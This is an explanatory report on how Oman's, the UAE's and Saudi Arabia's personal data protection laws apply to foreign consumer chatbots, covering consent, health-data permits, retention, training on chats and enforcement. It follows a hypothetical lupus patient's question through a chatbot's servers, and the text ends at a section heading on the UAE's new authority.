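# How Gulf states govern consumer AI and personal data: Oman, the UAE and Saudi Arabia

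## What is being governed, and what happens to a message typed into a chatbot?

Consumer AI in the Gulf is mostly a few chatbots that American and Chinese companies build and run. People in Muscat, Dubai and Riyadh use ChatGPT, Gemini or DeepSeek, often for free, and the companies receive whatever users type. Oman, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia each have a Personal Data Protection Law (PDPL), which limits what organisations may do with information about people. Each also has a national AI strategy and some rules about keeping data in the country. It is much less clear how far any of this applies to a company in California.

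All three states are monarchies that legislate by decree. In Oman, Sultan Haitham bin Tarik makes law with advice from a two-chamber council, and voters elect only the lower chamber. King Salman and his son Mohammed bin Salman, the crown prince and prime minister, govern Saudi Arabia alongside an appointed consultative assembly. The UAE is a federation of seven emirates whose hereditary rulers choose a president from among themselves. No parliament in these states can block a law the ruler wants, and the offices that enforce data protection belong to the executive.

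The three states are useful to compare because they have similar laws but very different resources. Their rulers issued personal data protection laws between September 2021 and February 2022, all borrowing from the same European model. But Oman has roughly 5 million people, the UAE 11 million and Saudi Arabia 35 million, and only the UAE and Saudi Arabia have put very large sums into AI companies and data centres. If foreign developers treat Omanis as well as they treat Emiratis, the law is probably part of the reason. If they treat Omanis worse, money and electricity are likelier explanations.

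The other Gulf monarchies have data rules too. Qatar adopted the region's first general privacy statute, Law No. 13 of 2016, and Bahrain followed with Law No. 30 of 2018. Kuwait has relied on a narrower Data Privacy Protection Regulation, which covers only service providers licensed by its telecoms regulator. The regulator issued it in 2021 and replaced it in 2024.

### How many people use these tools

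The only figures that compare the Gulf states on the same measure come from Microsoft, which sells AI products in the region. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) ranked the UAE first in the world for January to March, when 70.1% of people aged 15 to 64 had used a generative AI product. The share was 29.4% in Saudi Arabia, 26.5% in Oman, 41.8% in Qatar and 21.1% in Kuwait. For April to June, it rose to 73.3% in the UAE and 31.4% in Saudi Arabia, against a world average of 18.8%, according to Al Bayan's *الإمارات تتصدر استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي عالمياً بنسبة 73.3 %* (2026).

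Microsoft estimates AI use from anonymised usage records on its own platforms, not from surveys, and scales those records up for device access and phone use (Misra, Wang and colleagues, *Measuring AI Diffusion*, 2025). In countries where people mostly use phones, much of the estimate must rest on that scaling. Some countries have too little data and get a regional average instead (Our World in Data, *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI*, 2026). In Microsoft's table, for example, twelve West African countries have identical figures for every period. Oman's figures match no other country's, so they are presumably an estimate for Oman itself.

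National surveys give higher numbers. Oman's National Centre for Statistics and Information questioned 2,000 citizens aged 18 and over in May 2026, and 43% had used AI tools. The 68% in the title of Tridwip's *68% Omanis surveyed use AI regularly* (2026) is almost certainly a share of those users, or about 29% of the whole sample, because regular users can't outnumber people who have ever used AI. That 29% is close to Microsoft's 26.5%, although Microsoft's figure includes Oman's large expatriate population and the survey covered only citizens. Oman Observer's *43% of Omanis use AI applications* (2026) also reports the 43%.

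In Saudi Arabia, 45.2% of internet users used AI tools, according to the 2025 report of CST, the communications regulator. That was more than double the previous year's share, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia’s Use of AI Tools Surges to 45.2%*. Deloitte's *AI becomes default for Saudi consumers* put the share at 66% in a survey of 1,000 people aged 18 to 50. Part of the gap is due to age, since Deloitte left out older people, who use AI least.

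| Country | Share using AI | Who measured it | Whom the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 73.3% | Microsoft, April–June 2026 | People aged 15–64, estimated from usage records |
| Saudi Arabia | 31.4% | Microsoft, April–June 2026 | People aged 15–64, estimated from usage records |
| Saudi Arabia | 45.2% | CST, 2025 report | Internet users |
| Saudi Arabia | 66% | Deloitte, 2026 report | Consumers aged 18–50, by survey |
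| Oman | 26.5% | Microsoft, January–March 2026 | People aged 15–64, estimated from usage records |
| Oman | 43% | National statistics centre, May 2026 | Citizens aged 18 and over, by survey |

Foreign products account for most of this use. Middle East AI News' *45% of Saudi Internet users now use AI* lists ChatGPT as the most downloaded AI app in the kingdom, followed by Google's Gemini and China's DeepSeek, with the Saudi-made HUMAIN app in tenth place. The Omani statisticians found that many users worried about leaks but still shared personal details and photographs with AI products.

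### The path of one message

Suppose an adult living in one of the three countries has just learned that she has lupus. She opens the free version of a chatbot made by a foreign company with no office in her country, and asks whether she can safely become pregnant while taking her medicine.

To get an account, she gives an email address or phone number and accepts the company's terms. The company's servers also log her IP address, which shows roughly where she is, and some details of her phone. ChatGPT will answer people without an account, but its servers still log this data. Accepting the terms makes a contract, usually with an American company. OpenAI, for instance, contracts with users in the European Economic Area through an Irish subsidiary, while a user in Muscat contracts with the company in the United States.

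When a user presses send, her phone encrypts the message. Her mobile operator can see that she connected to the chatbot, but not what she wrote. The encryption ends at the chatbot company's servers, because the software there needs readable text to answer. WhatsApp can hide messages from the company that runs it because that company only carries them to someone else, whereas a chatbot company is the recipient.

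The server then joins her question to the company's standing instructions, the earlier part of the conversation and, if she has left a memory feature on, notes from older chats. A model running on specialised chips uses all of this to produce a reply, a fragment of a word at a time. This step, called inference, does not change the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its answers. The chips may be in any country where the company has capacity, and some companies now let certain customers choose the location.

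Her chat survives because the company saves it separately. Companies keep chats for different lengths of time and often revise their policies. At the end of 2025, OpenAI kept a ChatGPT conversation until the user deleted it. Google kept Gemini chats for 18 months by default, and users could shorten or lengthen that. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had just tied storage to training. It kept chats for up to five years if the user let it train on them, and otherwise removed deleted chats from its systems within 30 days.

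People may read the chat, too. Automated filters scan conversations for signs of abuse and pass some to staff or contractors. Google also had reviewers read a sample of Gemini chats to improve the product, and it warned users not to type anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. It detached those chats from the user's account before review and kept them for up to three years, even if the user deleted the original. An abuse filter is unlikely to flag a question about lupus and pregnancy, but the question could easily be included in a sample reviewed for quality.

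The company may later use chats for training. It gathers many of them, tries to remove names and other identifiers, and uses the text to adjust the parameters of a future model. At the end of 2025, all three companies trained on consumer chats by default unless the user switched this off. Anthropic had trained on few consumer chats before that autumn, when it asked existing users to choose, with the switch preset to "on". A model usually retains a negligible amount from any single chat, but not always. In 2023 a team including Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, got ChatGPT to reproduce passages of its training text word for word, including strangers' contact details.

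If she deletes the chat, it disappears from her screen immediately. OpenAI's rule was to erase its own copy within 30 days, with exceptions for security and legal duties. In May 2025, for example, a US judge hearing the New York Times's copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve consumer chats it would otherwise have erased. The order applied until late September and covered users far from the United States who had nothing to do with the case. Deleting a chat also doesn't remove its influence from a model already trained on it. Engineers have no dependable way to remove one person's text from a model's parameters except by retraining the model without it.

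### The legal vocabulary

The legal terms used here come largely from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. It gives people rights over information about them, such as the right to see it and in many cases to have it erased, and it requires organisations to have a legal ground for every use of that information. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Governments well outside Europe have copied its structure, partly because the EU lets data flow freely to countries whose protection it judges equivalent to its own. The three Gulf PDPLs adopted much of the GDPR's vocabulary, but not its requirement that the regulator be independent of the government.

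*Personal data* is information that identifies a living person or makes that person identifiable. Her email address qualifies, and so does the lupus question once the company stores it with that address. *Sensitive data* is personal data that gets extra protection, such as health, biometric and religious data. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2024 that even an online order for non-prescription medicines can be health data, because someone could infer the buyer's condition from it. By that reasoning, a chatbot company holds a very large amount of sensitive data that it never asked for.

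The *controller* is the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, and a *processor* handles the data on the controller's behalf. In the consumer tier, the free or individually paid version of a chatbot, the chatbot company is the controller because it decides how long to keep a user's question and whether to train on it. A cloud firm that rents servers to the company is a processor.

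Under the GDPR, *consent* must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and for health data it must also be explicit. A company can argue that she consented by typing the question, since she chose to disclose her illness, under terms she had accepted, to get an answer she wanted. But consent has to be specific, and agreeing to get an answer is hard to read as agreeing to years of storage, a stranger reading the chat and its use as training data. European law also lets companies process ordinary personal data without consent, for example where they have a "legitimate interest" that the person's own interests don't outweigh. That ground is not enough by itself for health data, so the argument about consent matters more in her case than it would if she had asked for a recipe.

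*Extraterritorial scope* is a law's reach over companies outside the country that issued it. The GDPR covers a foreign company that offers goods or services to people in the EU, even free ones, or that monitors their behaviour there. The Gulf laws differ in how plainly they claim a similar reach, which is harder to enforce than to claim. A regulator in Muscat can write to a company in San Francisco, but if the company has no local office, staff or bank account, the regulator has no local assets from which to collect a fine.

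### When an organisation signs the contract

If she instead types the same words into an app her hospital provides, using a business version of the same chatbot, the hospital is the controller and the AI company is its processor. A contract binds the company on what it may do with the text. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all promised not to train on business customers' data by default. OpenAI let administrators of its enterprise product set how long to keep chats, and it agreed to retain no content for some customers who connect their own software to its models. The 2025 preservation order did not affect OpenAI's enterprise customers.

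The regulator's main gain is a local organisation it can hold responsible. The hospital is in the country, holds a licence there and can pay a fine, so the regulator can set terms for the hospital and leave it to pass them on to the AI company by contract. The drawback for the patient is that the hospital's administrators may now be able to read what she asked, but someone within the regulator's reach is answerable for her messages, unlike in the consumer tier. Most of the adoption figures above presumably reflect people using consumer apps on their own phones, which are harder to regulate.

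### Privacy, content and safety

A government that is unhappy with a chatbot could object to how the company handles privacy, content or safety. Privacy covers where data goes and how long the company keeps it. Content covers what the model tells people about religion, politics or medicine. Safety covers how the company tests a model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a weapon or break into computer systems, and how it decides whether to release the model.

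Companies can change their privacy practices one country at a time. OpenAI already assigns Europeans to a different legal entity, and a shorter storage period for accounts in Oman would take some engineering and changes to settings. Companies can also control content by country, adding instructions or filters for local users without changing the underlying model. A state can therefore get changes for its own residents without persuading a company to treat anyone else differently.

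Safety practice is much harder to divide by country. The company tests a model before release, usually near its headquarters, and then serves much the same model everywhere, so careless testing affects users in Muscat and London alike. A small state can refuse or delay a release on its own territory, which protects its residents from some harms but doesn't make the company test any better. A model that helps someone abroad attack a Gulf port's computers endangers the port whether or not the chatbot is available locally.

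These aims also conflict. A company that deletes every chat immediately has little evidence for detecting misuse of its model. Anthropic, for example, kept chats for up to two years if its systems had flagged them for breaking its rules. A government that wants a chatbot to report forbidden speech needs the company to read and keep more of what residents type, including the lupus question.

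## What does Oman's data protection law require of a foreign chatbot company?

Since September 2026, Oman's data protection law has imposed extensive requirements on foreign chatbot companies. For example, if a woman in Muscat asks a chatbot about lupus and pregnancy, the company probably needs her explicit consent and a government permit before it may store her question, and it must erase the question once the purpose for holding it ends. There is no public sign yet that the government has made any company comply.

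### From decree to enforcement

Sultan Haitham issued Oman's Personal Data Protection Law (PDPL) as Royal Decree 6/2022 on 9 February 2022, to take effect a year later. It replaced a single chapter of a 2008 law on electronic transactions. Decree (2022), an Omani legal publisher, keeps an up-to-date English translation. The law has 32 articles and leaves much of the detail to the regulator, the Ministry of Transport, Communications and Information Technology.

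The ministry took two years to write that detail. In February 2024 it issued the executive regulations, the rules that put the law into practice, as Ministerial Decision 34/2024 and gave companies a year to comply. Ministerial Decision 6/2025 added another year, so the law became fully enforceable only on 5 February 2026, according to *Oman personal data protection law*, a briefing from the international law firm CMS. Decree's *Toolkit*, written shortly before that date, told companies that nobody was implementing the law in practice.

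Seven months later, the sultan amended the law by Royal Decree 68/2026 (translated in Decree, 2026), which replaced nine articles and added two. The amendments took effect on 7 September 2026.

### People in Oman, wherever the servers are

The new Article 2 of Oman's data protection law covers the personal data of "natural persons in the Sultanate of Oman", whether the processing happens inside the country or outside. Before the amendments, a chatbot company with all its servers in Texas could plausibly argue that the law didn't apply to it because it processed nothing in Oman. CMS's lawyers thought the law covered processing inside the country, and they knew of no official guidance that extended it to foreign companies merely because they served people there.

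The law applies to a foreign company if the person whose data it handles is in Oman. The final text of the amendments mentions neither residency nor citizenship, so it protects an Indian engineer in Sohar and a tourist in Salalah as well as Omanis. In June 2026 the law firm Trowers & Hamlins had expected the amendments to depend on residency. The law is also wider than the GDPR, as CMS pointed out after the amendments, because it covers foreign companies that neither offer anything to people in Oman nor monitor them. A hobby forum in Brazil with one member in Muscat is covered. The ministry can't pursue every such site, so in practice the article lets it choose whom to pursue. A chatbot company with thousands of users in Oman would be covered even under a GDPR-style test.

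The law may also apply when people use the chatbot without logging in. Its definition of personal data includes electronic identifiers, so a question stored with an IP address may count as personal data.

### Does a question about lupus need a permit?

Article 5 prohibits processing certain kinds of personal data without a permit from the ministry. These are health, genetic and biometric data, and data about racial origin, sex life, political and religious opinions, philosophical beliefs and criminal convictions. Health data means personal data about someone's physical or mental condition, or their medical care, that reveals their state of health. If a woman asks a chatbot whether she can become pregnant while taking her lupus medicine, and the company stores the question with her email address, it is processing health data.

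According to Al Tamimi's *Executive Regulation of the Omani Personal Data Protection Law is Finally Released* (2024), the company must name its data protection officer in its permit application, give its purpose, identify and classify the data, and list its processors, the outside parties who will receive the data, and the places where it will store or send it. The ministry then has 45 days to decide. If it doesn't reply, the regulations treat the application as rejected, and they treat an appeal to the minister the same way after 60 days without a reply. Decree's *The Wait is Finally Over*, a commentary on the regulations, called this approach "outrageous". A permit lasts up to five years.

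A clinic, or an employer with a fingerprint scanner, could fill in that form, but a chatbot company would struggle because it can't know in advance what people will tell it. Users type about their marriages, faith and criminal records, so an accurate application would have to cover nearly every category in Article 5.

If a user asks the chatbot about her illness, a contract with her can at most replace her consent, and the company still needs the permit. The new Article 10 bis allows processing without consent when it is part of carrying out a contract with the person, but it is worded as an exception to Article 10, the consent rule. The permit rule has its own exceptions in Article 5 bis: an employer handling its own staff's data, cameras that the authorities require for security, and any further case the minister adds by decision. None of these covers a member of the public asking a chatbot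 about her health.

The contract argument was stronger under the original law. Article 3 listed contracts among the matters to which the law did not apply, so a company could claim that it needed neither consent nor a permit, though CMS's lawyers had found the effect of those exclusions unclear. The amendments moved the contract exception into Article 10 bis, which made contract-based processing subject to the rest of the law, including the permit rule.

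Omani commentary mostly supports this reading. Al-Harthy (2026) writes in *An Overview of Oman's Personal Data Protection Law* that health records still require a ministry permit, subject only to Article 5 bis. Mohammed Ibrahim Al Zadjali, a lawyer interviewed for Times of Oman's *Protection of Employee Data under Omani Law* (2026), likewise described the new staff-data rule as an exception to the permit requirement. CMS treats the exceptions in both articles as cases where a company may process data without consent. That looks like a misreading of Article 5 bis, which lifts only the prohibition in Article 5. Even if CMS is right, none of the cases in Article 5 bis would cover a chatbot company. All three sources are short explainers for employers and general readers, and none discusses chatbots.

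A better objection is that the company never asked about her health. In all of Decree's examples of organisations that need a permit, the organisation asks for the data, as when employers take fingerprints or businesses collect customers' allergies. But the law's definition of processing includes recording, storing and analysing data, however the data arrived. Read literally, the rule would therefore cover every email provider whose customers write about their illnesses, and the ministry can hardly want them all to apply for permits. It may well limit the rule to organisations that set out to collect sensitive data. Article 5 doesn't make that distinction, but the minister could make it by decision under Article 5 bis.

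### Consent, and what the contract exception covers

The company generally needs explicit consent to process personal data, and it must be able to prove that consent. For health data, it needs the permit as well. Under the amended Article 10, the request for consent must identify the controller and any processor, explain how to reach the data protection officer, and state the purposes and nature of the processing. According to PwC's *Sultanate of Oman Personal Data Protection Law Series*, the regulations also require that consent be given by a legally competent person, clearly and without coercion, in writing, electronically or by another means the controller chooses.

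A clear screen with a box to tick could meet all these requirements. A single click to accept terms that link to a long privacy policy is less likely to, because the request itself has to contain the information. CMS also advises treating the Arabic version of a privacy notice as the main one, and reports that the ministry would like the data protection officer to be in Oman, which would be awkward for a company with no office there.

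*Data Subject Rights Under Oman's PDPL* (Al-Hinai, Al-Hajri and colleagues, 2026), by four legal fellows at Decree, criticised the old law for relying so heavily on consent. The fellows argued that people who must consent to get a service aren't consenting freely, and that a company that needs consent for everything will collect one broad agreement at the start. They wanted Oman to recognise contracts and legitimate interests as separate legal grounds for processing data, with safeguards. The amendments partly did this through the contract exception.

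The scope of that exception depends on whether the processing must be necessary to perform the contract. CMS summarises the exception as requiring this, as European law does. Al-Hinai and colleagues recall that Meta tried to justify behavioural advertising on that ground and lost before the EU's data protection board and its Court of Justice. In Decree's translation, however, the Omani article covers processing "in the execution of a contract", without mentioning necessity. A company could therefore write training into its terms of service and argue that training on chats is part of executing the contract. The contract must also include evidence that the processing complies with Omani law. Terms written for the whole world probably contain none, though a lawyer could easily add a clause.

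The amendments did not add a general legitimate interest ground, which makes Oman stricter than the EU on this point. OpenAI relies on legitimate interests to train on European consumers' chats. In Oman it would need explicit consent or would have to argue that training is part of its contract with users, and a training switch preset to "on" is hard to describe as explicit consent. The lack of a legitimate interest ground also affects work that protects users. Al-Hinai and colleagues give fraud detection and network security as examples of processing that shouldn't depend on consent, and scanning chats for abuse is similar. Someone planning to misuse a model is unlikely to consent to monitoring, so the company would have to argue that monitoring is part of the contract because its terms forbid misuse.

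CMS notes that the minister can add further cases under Article 5 bis and calls this an area to watch. But such a decision would presumably waive only the permit. A legitimate interest exception to consent seems to need another royal decree.

### Can the company keep her chat for training?

Controllers and processors must now erase personal data "immediately" once the purpose of processing ends. Article 15 allows only two exceptions, an ongoing dispute with the person the data is about and an obligation under a law or court decision. The second seems wide enough to cover an order like the 2025 American one that made OpenAI preserve deleted chats, since the article doesn't require the court to be Omani.

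How long the company may keep a chat then depends largely on why it collected it. If the purpose was to answer her question, that purpose ended when she read the reply. Saved history is a separate service, so the company can defend keeping the chat until she deletes it. Once she does, OpenAI's rule of erasing within 30 days looks too slow for a duty to erase immediately. Anthropic stored flagged conversations for up to two years, which is defensible only if detecting abuse was one of the stated purposes.

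Training is a separate purpose, and Article 10 prohibits changing the purpose of processing without the person's explicit consent. If the company named training in a proper request and the user agreed, it may keep the chat until the training is done. The law sets no maximum period. It makes sense to treat the training as done once the company has trained the model, or set of models, that the request described. If the purpose instead continued for every later model, Article 15 would not limit how long an AI company could keep chats.

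Removing her name first would help the company, since text that nobody can trace to a person isn't personal data, but it wouldn't always be enough. In a country as small as Oman, a rare illness, a pregnancy and the name of a hospital can together identify someone.

She can also withdraw her consent, but under Article 11 this doesn't affect past processing. The company would have to erase the stored chat but could apparently keep the model it had trained on it. The regulations also let a company refuse requests that need extraordinary effort, as retraining a frontier model to remove her chat surely would. Decree considered this ground for refusal unreasonable in general, because some difficult requests are very important, such as moving a patient's records between private hospitals.

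### Training on public web pages

Most training text comes from the open web, and much of it is about people. Under Article 10 bis of the amended law, a company needs no consent for data that is available to the public in a way that doesn't breach the law. A company collecting web pages may therefore copy an Omani professor's published biography without asking her.

A developer can't rely on the exception for public data to use a leaked customer database or private photographs that someone else posted unlawfully, and a program that copies billions of pages can't reliably tell which material was posted lawfully. The exception also doesn't remove the need for a permit. If the woman with lupus writes about her illness on a public blog, a developer that trains on it appears to need a permit, just as it does for her chat. The GDPR lets a company process health data that a person has "manifestly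 made public" herself, provided it also has an ordinary legal ground, but Oman has no equivalent in Article 5 bis. The rule for children has no exception for public pages either.

The original law excluded public data until September, so these problems barely arose and few developers can have planned for them. To get a general permit for web data, the obvious solution, a developer would have to tell the ministry what sensitive data it had collected, which the developer probably doesn't know.

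### Automated answers and children

Decree noted in 2024 that the law didn't address artificial intelligence. The amendments come closer to doing so by defining *automated processing* as processing by an electronic system with no human involvement or only limited human supervision, which clearly covers a chatbot. Under Article 14, the chatbot's operator must take appropriate measures to protect the confidentiality of personal data and to avoid harming the person it concerns.

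If the ministry reads the duty to avoid harm broadly, the duty could apply to a chatbot's answers. Some lupus drugs, such as mycophenolate, can cause miscarriage and birth defects, while doctors usually advise patients to stay on hydroxychloroquine during pregnancy. A chatbot that confused the two could do serious harm. But the article is part of a privacy law, and it is at least as natural to read it as covering only harm from the handling of data.

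Article 14 also gives people a right to object to decisions that result from automated processing, and a human must then take part in the review. Decree's *New Amendments to the Personal Data Protection Law* (2026) gives the example of software that filters job applications, and CMS mentions credit checks and insurance. Advice about medicine isn't such a decision, since the woman still chooses what to do. But if an automatic filter misread her question and closed her account, she could ask for a person to review that decision.

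The company may not know that the user is an adult. Article 6 prohibits processing a child's data without a guardian's approval unless the processing is in the child's best interest. According to Al Tamimi, the regulations also require the company to collect as little data as possible and let the guardian see and correct it. Terms that tell teenagers to get a parent's permission don't show that any parent gave it. The contract exception applies only to Article 10, so it doesn't exempt the company from Article 6.

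### Fines, orders and the enforcement record

Most breaches are criminal offences, for which a court sets the fine. The rial is worth about $2.60.

| Breach | Article | Fine in Omani rials (OMR) | Roughly in US dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing without valid consent | 10 | 500–2,000 | $1,300–5,200 |
| Keeping data after its purpose ends | 15 | 1,000–5,000 | $2,600–13,000 |
| Having no data protection officer, or not cooperating with the ministry | 18, 20 | 1,000–5,000 | $2,600–13,000 |
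| Breaking the rules on automated processing | 14 | 5,000–10,000 | $13,000–26,000 |
| Processing sensitive data without a permit | 5 | 15,000–20,000 | $39,000–52,000 |
| Processing a child's data without a guardian's approval | 6 | 15,000–20,000 | $39,000–52,000 |
| Offence by a company's officials, or with their approval or gross negligence | 30 | 5,000–100,000 | $13,000–260,000 |

Sending data abroad unlawfully, under Article 23, is the exception and carries much larger fines. CMS describes the amendments as strengthening enforcement, but the fines for breaking the rules on consent and processing controls match those in Decree's earlier toolkit. Consent is central to the law, yet violating it carries the lowest fines. For the lupus question, the larger fine would be for the missing permit. Because a company's managers choose its default settings, a court could probably apply Article 30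 and impose a fine of up to OMR 100,000. Under the GDPR, a company with $10 billion in turnover could face a fine of $400 million.

The ministry can also impose administrative fines of up to OMR 2,000 without going to court. Al Tamimi and Al-Harthy both read this as a limit per violation, but the law doesn't define a violation. If the ministry counted each user as a separate violation, fines for 10,000 users could reach OMR 20 million. That would be an aggressive reading, and the ministry has no visible record of fining anyone.

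The ministry's orders matter more than fines. Under Article 8 it can warn a company, order it to erase data, suspend its processing temporarily or permanently, and suspend transfers to another country. It can also require the company to hire an outside auditor and to supply documents within 30 days. These are serious powers over a hospital in Muscat, but a company with no office in Oman can ignore a suspension order unless someone inside the country can cut off its service. Article 8 doesn't mention blocking an app, though it allows the regulations to add other measures.

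The user's own route is slow. She writes to the company, which has 45 days to answer. If it refuses or doesn't reply, she has 30 days to complain to the ministry, which has 60 days to decide. If the ministry doesn't reply either, that also counts as rejection, so she could wait three and a half months without an answer from either. Al-Hinai and colleagues wrote that her options end there, with no right to compensation and no way to take the company to court. Decree thought she could challenge the ministry's silence before the administrative courts, but doubted that anyone should have to do so over a simple request for data.

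By early December 2026 there was no published fine, suspension order or other penalty under the law. This is weak evidence of how the ministry will behave, because it had been able to enforce the law fully for only ten months and to rely on the new Article 2 for only three. It may also have sent private warnings, since the law doesn't require it to publish them. The law firms CMS and Trowers & Hamlins, whose clients would be among the first to hear of a case, both wrote in 2026 that it remained to be seen how the law would be applied in practice.

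## Which data protection rules apply in the UAE, and who enforces them?

The UAE issued its federal data protection law in September 2021, five months before Oman issued its own, but there is no sign that anyone has enforced it. The Cabinet has not written the detailed rules that much of the law depends on, and the office meant to enforce it never fully opened. Two financial districts, one in Dubai and one in Abu Dhabi, have their own data protection laws and regulators, and those regulators do act against companies. Users' protection therefore depends mainly on where the company holding their data is established.

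### Where the company is decides which law applies

The UAE's PDPL, Federal Decree-Law 45 of 2021, applies across the country, with exceptions listed in Article 2. The official English text, the UAE government's *Federal Decree by Law Concerning the Protection of Personal Data* (2021), excludes government bodies, government data, health and banking data that have their own legislation, and companies in free zones that have their own data protection law.

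The UAE has more than forty free zones, which are areas with their own commercial rules. Most have no data protection law of their own, so the federal law applies to companies there. The main exceptions are the two financial free zones, the Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC) and Abu Dhabi Global Market (ADGM). A 2004 federal law exempts financial free zones from federal civil and commercial law, but not from criminal law, and both zones have English-language common-law courts. The DIFC has its Data Protection Law No. 5 of 2020, and ADGM has its Data Protection Regulations 2021. Both borrow heavily from the GDPR, as does the federal law.

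The law a private company must follow depends mostly on where it is based. A company incorporated in the DIFC follows the DIFC's law even when it processes data elsewhere, according to Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers. Companies incorporated elsewhere must also follow it when they process data inside the district. ADGM's regulations cover processing connected to a company's establishment there. Other companies come under the federal law, whether they operate from the mainland, an ordinary free zone or another country.

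The applicable law also depends on the kind of data. A private hospital in Sharjah handles patients' records under Federal Law 2 of 2019, on information technology in health care, but its payroll data comes under the federal data protection law. One corporate group can easily fall under several of these laws.

| Who holds the data | Law | Regulator | Fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private company on the mainland, in an ordinary free zone or abroad | Federal Decree-Law 45 of 2021 | Emirates Data Office, now merged into a new authority | None set |
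| Company in the DIFC | Data Protection Law No. 5 of 2020 | DIFC Commissioner of Data Protection | $10,000–100,000 for each listed breach |
| Company in ADGM | Data Protection Regulations 2021 | ADGM Commissioner of Data Protection | Up to $28 million |
| Hospital or clinic, for patients' records | Federal Law 2 of 2019 | Federal and local health authorities | Set in the health law |
| Bank, for customers' data | Federal Decree-Law 6 of 2025 | Central Bank | Set in the banking law |

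### What the federal law requires of a chatbot company

Article 2 of the federal law covers any controller or processor outside the UAE that processes the personal data of people inside it, even if the company has no office there and doesn't aim its service at people there. A San Francisco chatbot company with users in the UAE has therefore been covered since the law took effect on 2 January 2022, more than four years before Oman extended its own law in a similar way. The law applies even if those users live in the DIFC, because the free-zone exclusion applies to companies there, not to residents. A foreign company doesn't have to appoint a local representative, and its data protection officer may work abroad.

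If the woman asking about lupus lives in Dubai, the better reading is that the federal law covers her question. Article 2 of that law excludes only health data "that has legislation regulating its protection and processing", and the health law probably doesn't cover a general-purpose chatbot run from abroad, since it is about the health sector. The federal law's definition of sensitive data also includes information about a person's health, which would have little point if the law excluded all health data. Chambers lists health data as outside the federal law without qualification, which would probably leave her question covered by neither law.

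Article 4 prohibits processing personal data without consent, with ten exceptions. Consent must be specific, clear and unambiguous, and given through a positive statement or action. The company must be able to prove that it has consent and must tell the person that she can withdraw it. One exception covers processing necessary to perform a contract with her, which easily includes answering a question she asked under terms she accepted.

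The law requires no stronger legal ground for processing health data than for other personal data, which is surprising in a law so close to the GDPR. European law would require explicit consent, and Oman's would require a ministry permit as well. In the UAE, a company that processes a large volume of sensitive data must still appoint a data protection officer and assess the risks beforehand. The drafting process may help explain the omission. According to *Data protection laws*, a page on the UAE government's official portal, this was the first federal law that the government drafted in partnership with major technology companies.

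The contract exception doesn't cover training a future model on her chat, because that isn't necessary for answering her. Article 4 of the federal law doesn't include a company's "legitimate interests" as a ground for processing, although Chambers lists it as a ground under all three UAE data protection laws. The Cabinet could add it in the executive regulations. Unless it does, the company needs her consent, and a training switch preset to "on" doesn't provide that because it involves no positive action by the user. Article 7 also requires default settings that keep processing within its intended purpose.

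Article 5 lets a controller use data for a purpose "similar or close to" the one it collected the data for, and the company could argue that improving a chatbot is close to running one. This argument is stronger than any available in Oman, but it probably fails, because Article 5 limits what a company may do with data it already has a legal ground to process and doesn't obviously supply that ground.

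The UAE's federal law makes it easier than Oman's for companies to monitor chats for abuse. Article 4 allows processing that is necessary to protect the public interest, and it does not limit that exception to public bodies. A second exception covers processing necessary to protect the user's own interests. A company could rely on these exceptions to scan for someone planning an attack or for signs that a user is suicidal. In Oman, it would have to argue that monitoring is part of its contract with the user.

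Developers also have more freedom with the open web. The law requires no consent for data that a person has made public herself, so a developer may train on the woman's public blog about her illness. In Oman, this would apparently need a permit. The exception doesn't cover a post in which her cousin mentions the diagnosis. The law has no rule on children. EduVerse's *UAE — Personal Data Protection Law (Federal Decree-Law 45/2021)*, a reference page for education companies, confirmed this by searching the Arabic text for words such as "minor" and "guardian". A separate 2025 child safety law covers children online.

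A user's rights are close to the European ones. She can ask the company, free of charge, what kinds of data it processes about her, why, who receives the data and how it decides how long to keep it. She can have errors corrected and take her data to another service in a machine-readable form. She can have her chats erased if she withdraws her consent or if the company no longer needs them. If an automatic filter closes her account, she can ask for a person to review the decision, although she can't object to automation that she accepted in the contract. The law sets no deadline for the company's answer and gives no right to compensation, so a claim for damages would have to rest on general civil law.

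If the company ignores her, Article 24 lets her complain to the Emirates Data Office.

### Regulations that were due in March 2022

The Emirates Data Office never became fully operational, according to *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morgan Lewis. The UAE government's *Federal Decree by Law of 2021 Establishing of the Emirates Data Office* (2021) created the office on the same day as the data protection law and attached it to the Cabinet. The decree gave the office power to investigate companies, handle complaints and issue guidance, and required the telecoms regulator to provide administrative support for the first two years.

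The executive regulations are missing too. Article 28 of the data protection law gave the Cabinet six months, until 20 March 2022, to issue them. Article 29 gives companies six months from the date of issue to comply, and the Cabinet may extend this once by the same period. The regulations were still pending in November 2025, and Chambers' *Investing In... 2026* (2026) described the law as in force but not yet enforced. Morgan Lewis reported no change in June 2026. EduVerse searched the government's legislation portal in Arabic on 20 September 2026 and found no regulations, and there has been no sign of them since. If the Cabinet issued them in January 2027, companies would have until July 2027 to comply, or until January 2028 with the extension.

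Lawyers can disagree about what binds companies in the meantime. EduVerse treats the duties in Articles 5 to 23 as already in force, and the text supports this, since the law has applied since January 2022 and nothing in it suspends those articles. But Article 29 gives companies time to comply, which only makes sense if they may still be working towards compliance, and it would be odd to punish a company before that time had started. The question is academic for now because Article 26 leaves it to the Cabinet to list the violations and set the penalties, and the Cabinet has done neither.

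Companies must also report data breaches, but the missing regulations are meant to set the deadline. They are also meant to define the "large volume" of sensitive data that triggers extra duties for companies processing it. Until then, a small clinic's software supplier can't know whether those duties apply to it, though a chatbot company with millions of users surely exceeds any sensible threshold. The conditions for sending data abroad also depend on the regulations.

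The government has not explained the delay. Procedure may be part of the reason, because under Articles 26 and 28 the Cabinet acts on a proposal from the Data Office's director general, and an office that never began operating would have struggled to propose anything. This can't be the whole reason, since the government could have appointed and staffed the office at any time. Even a working office would have had limited powers in some investigations. It could demand a company's record of its processing, but under Article 7 it would need a decision from a judicial authority to obtain other information. Oman's ministry can demand documents on its own authority.

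### The new authority

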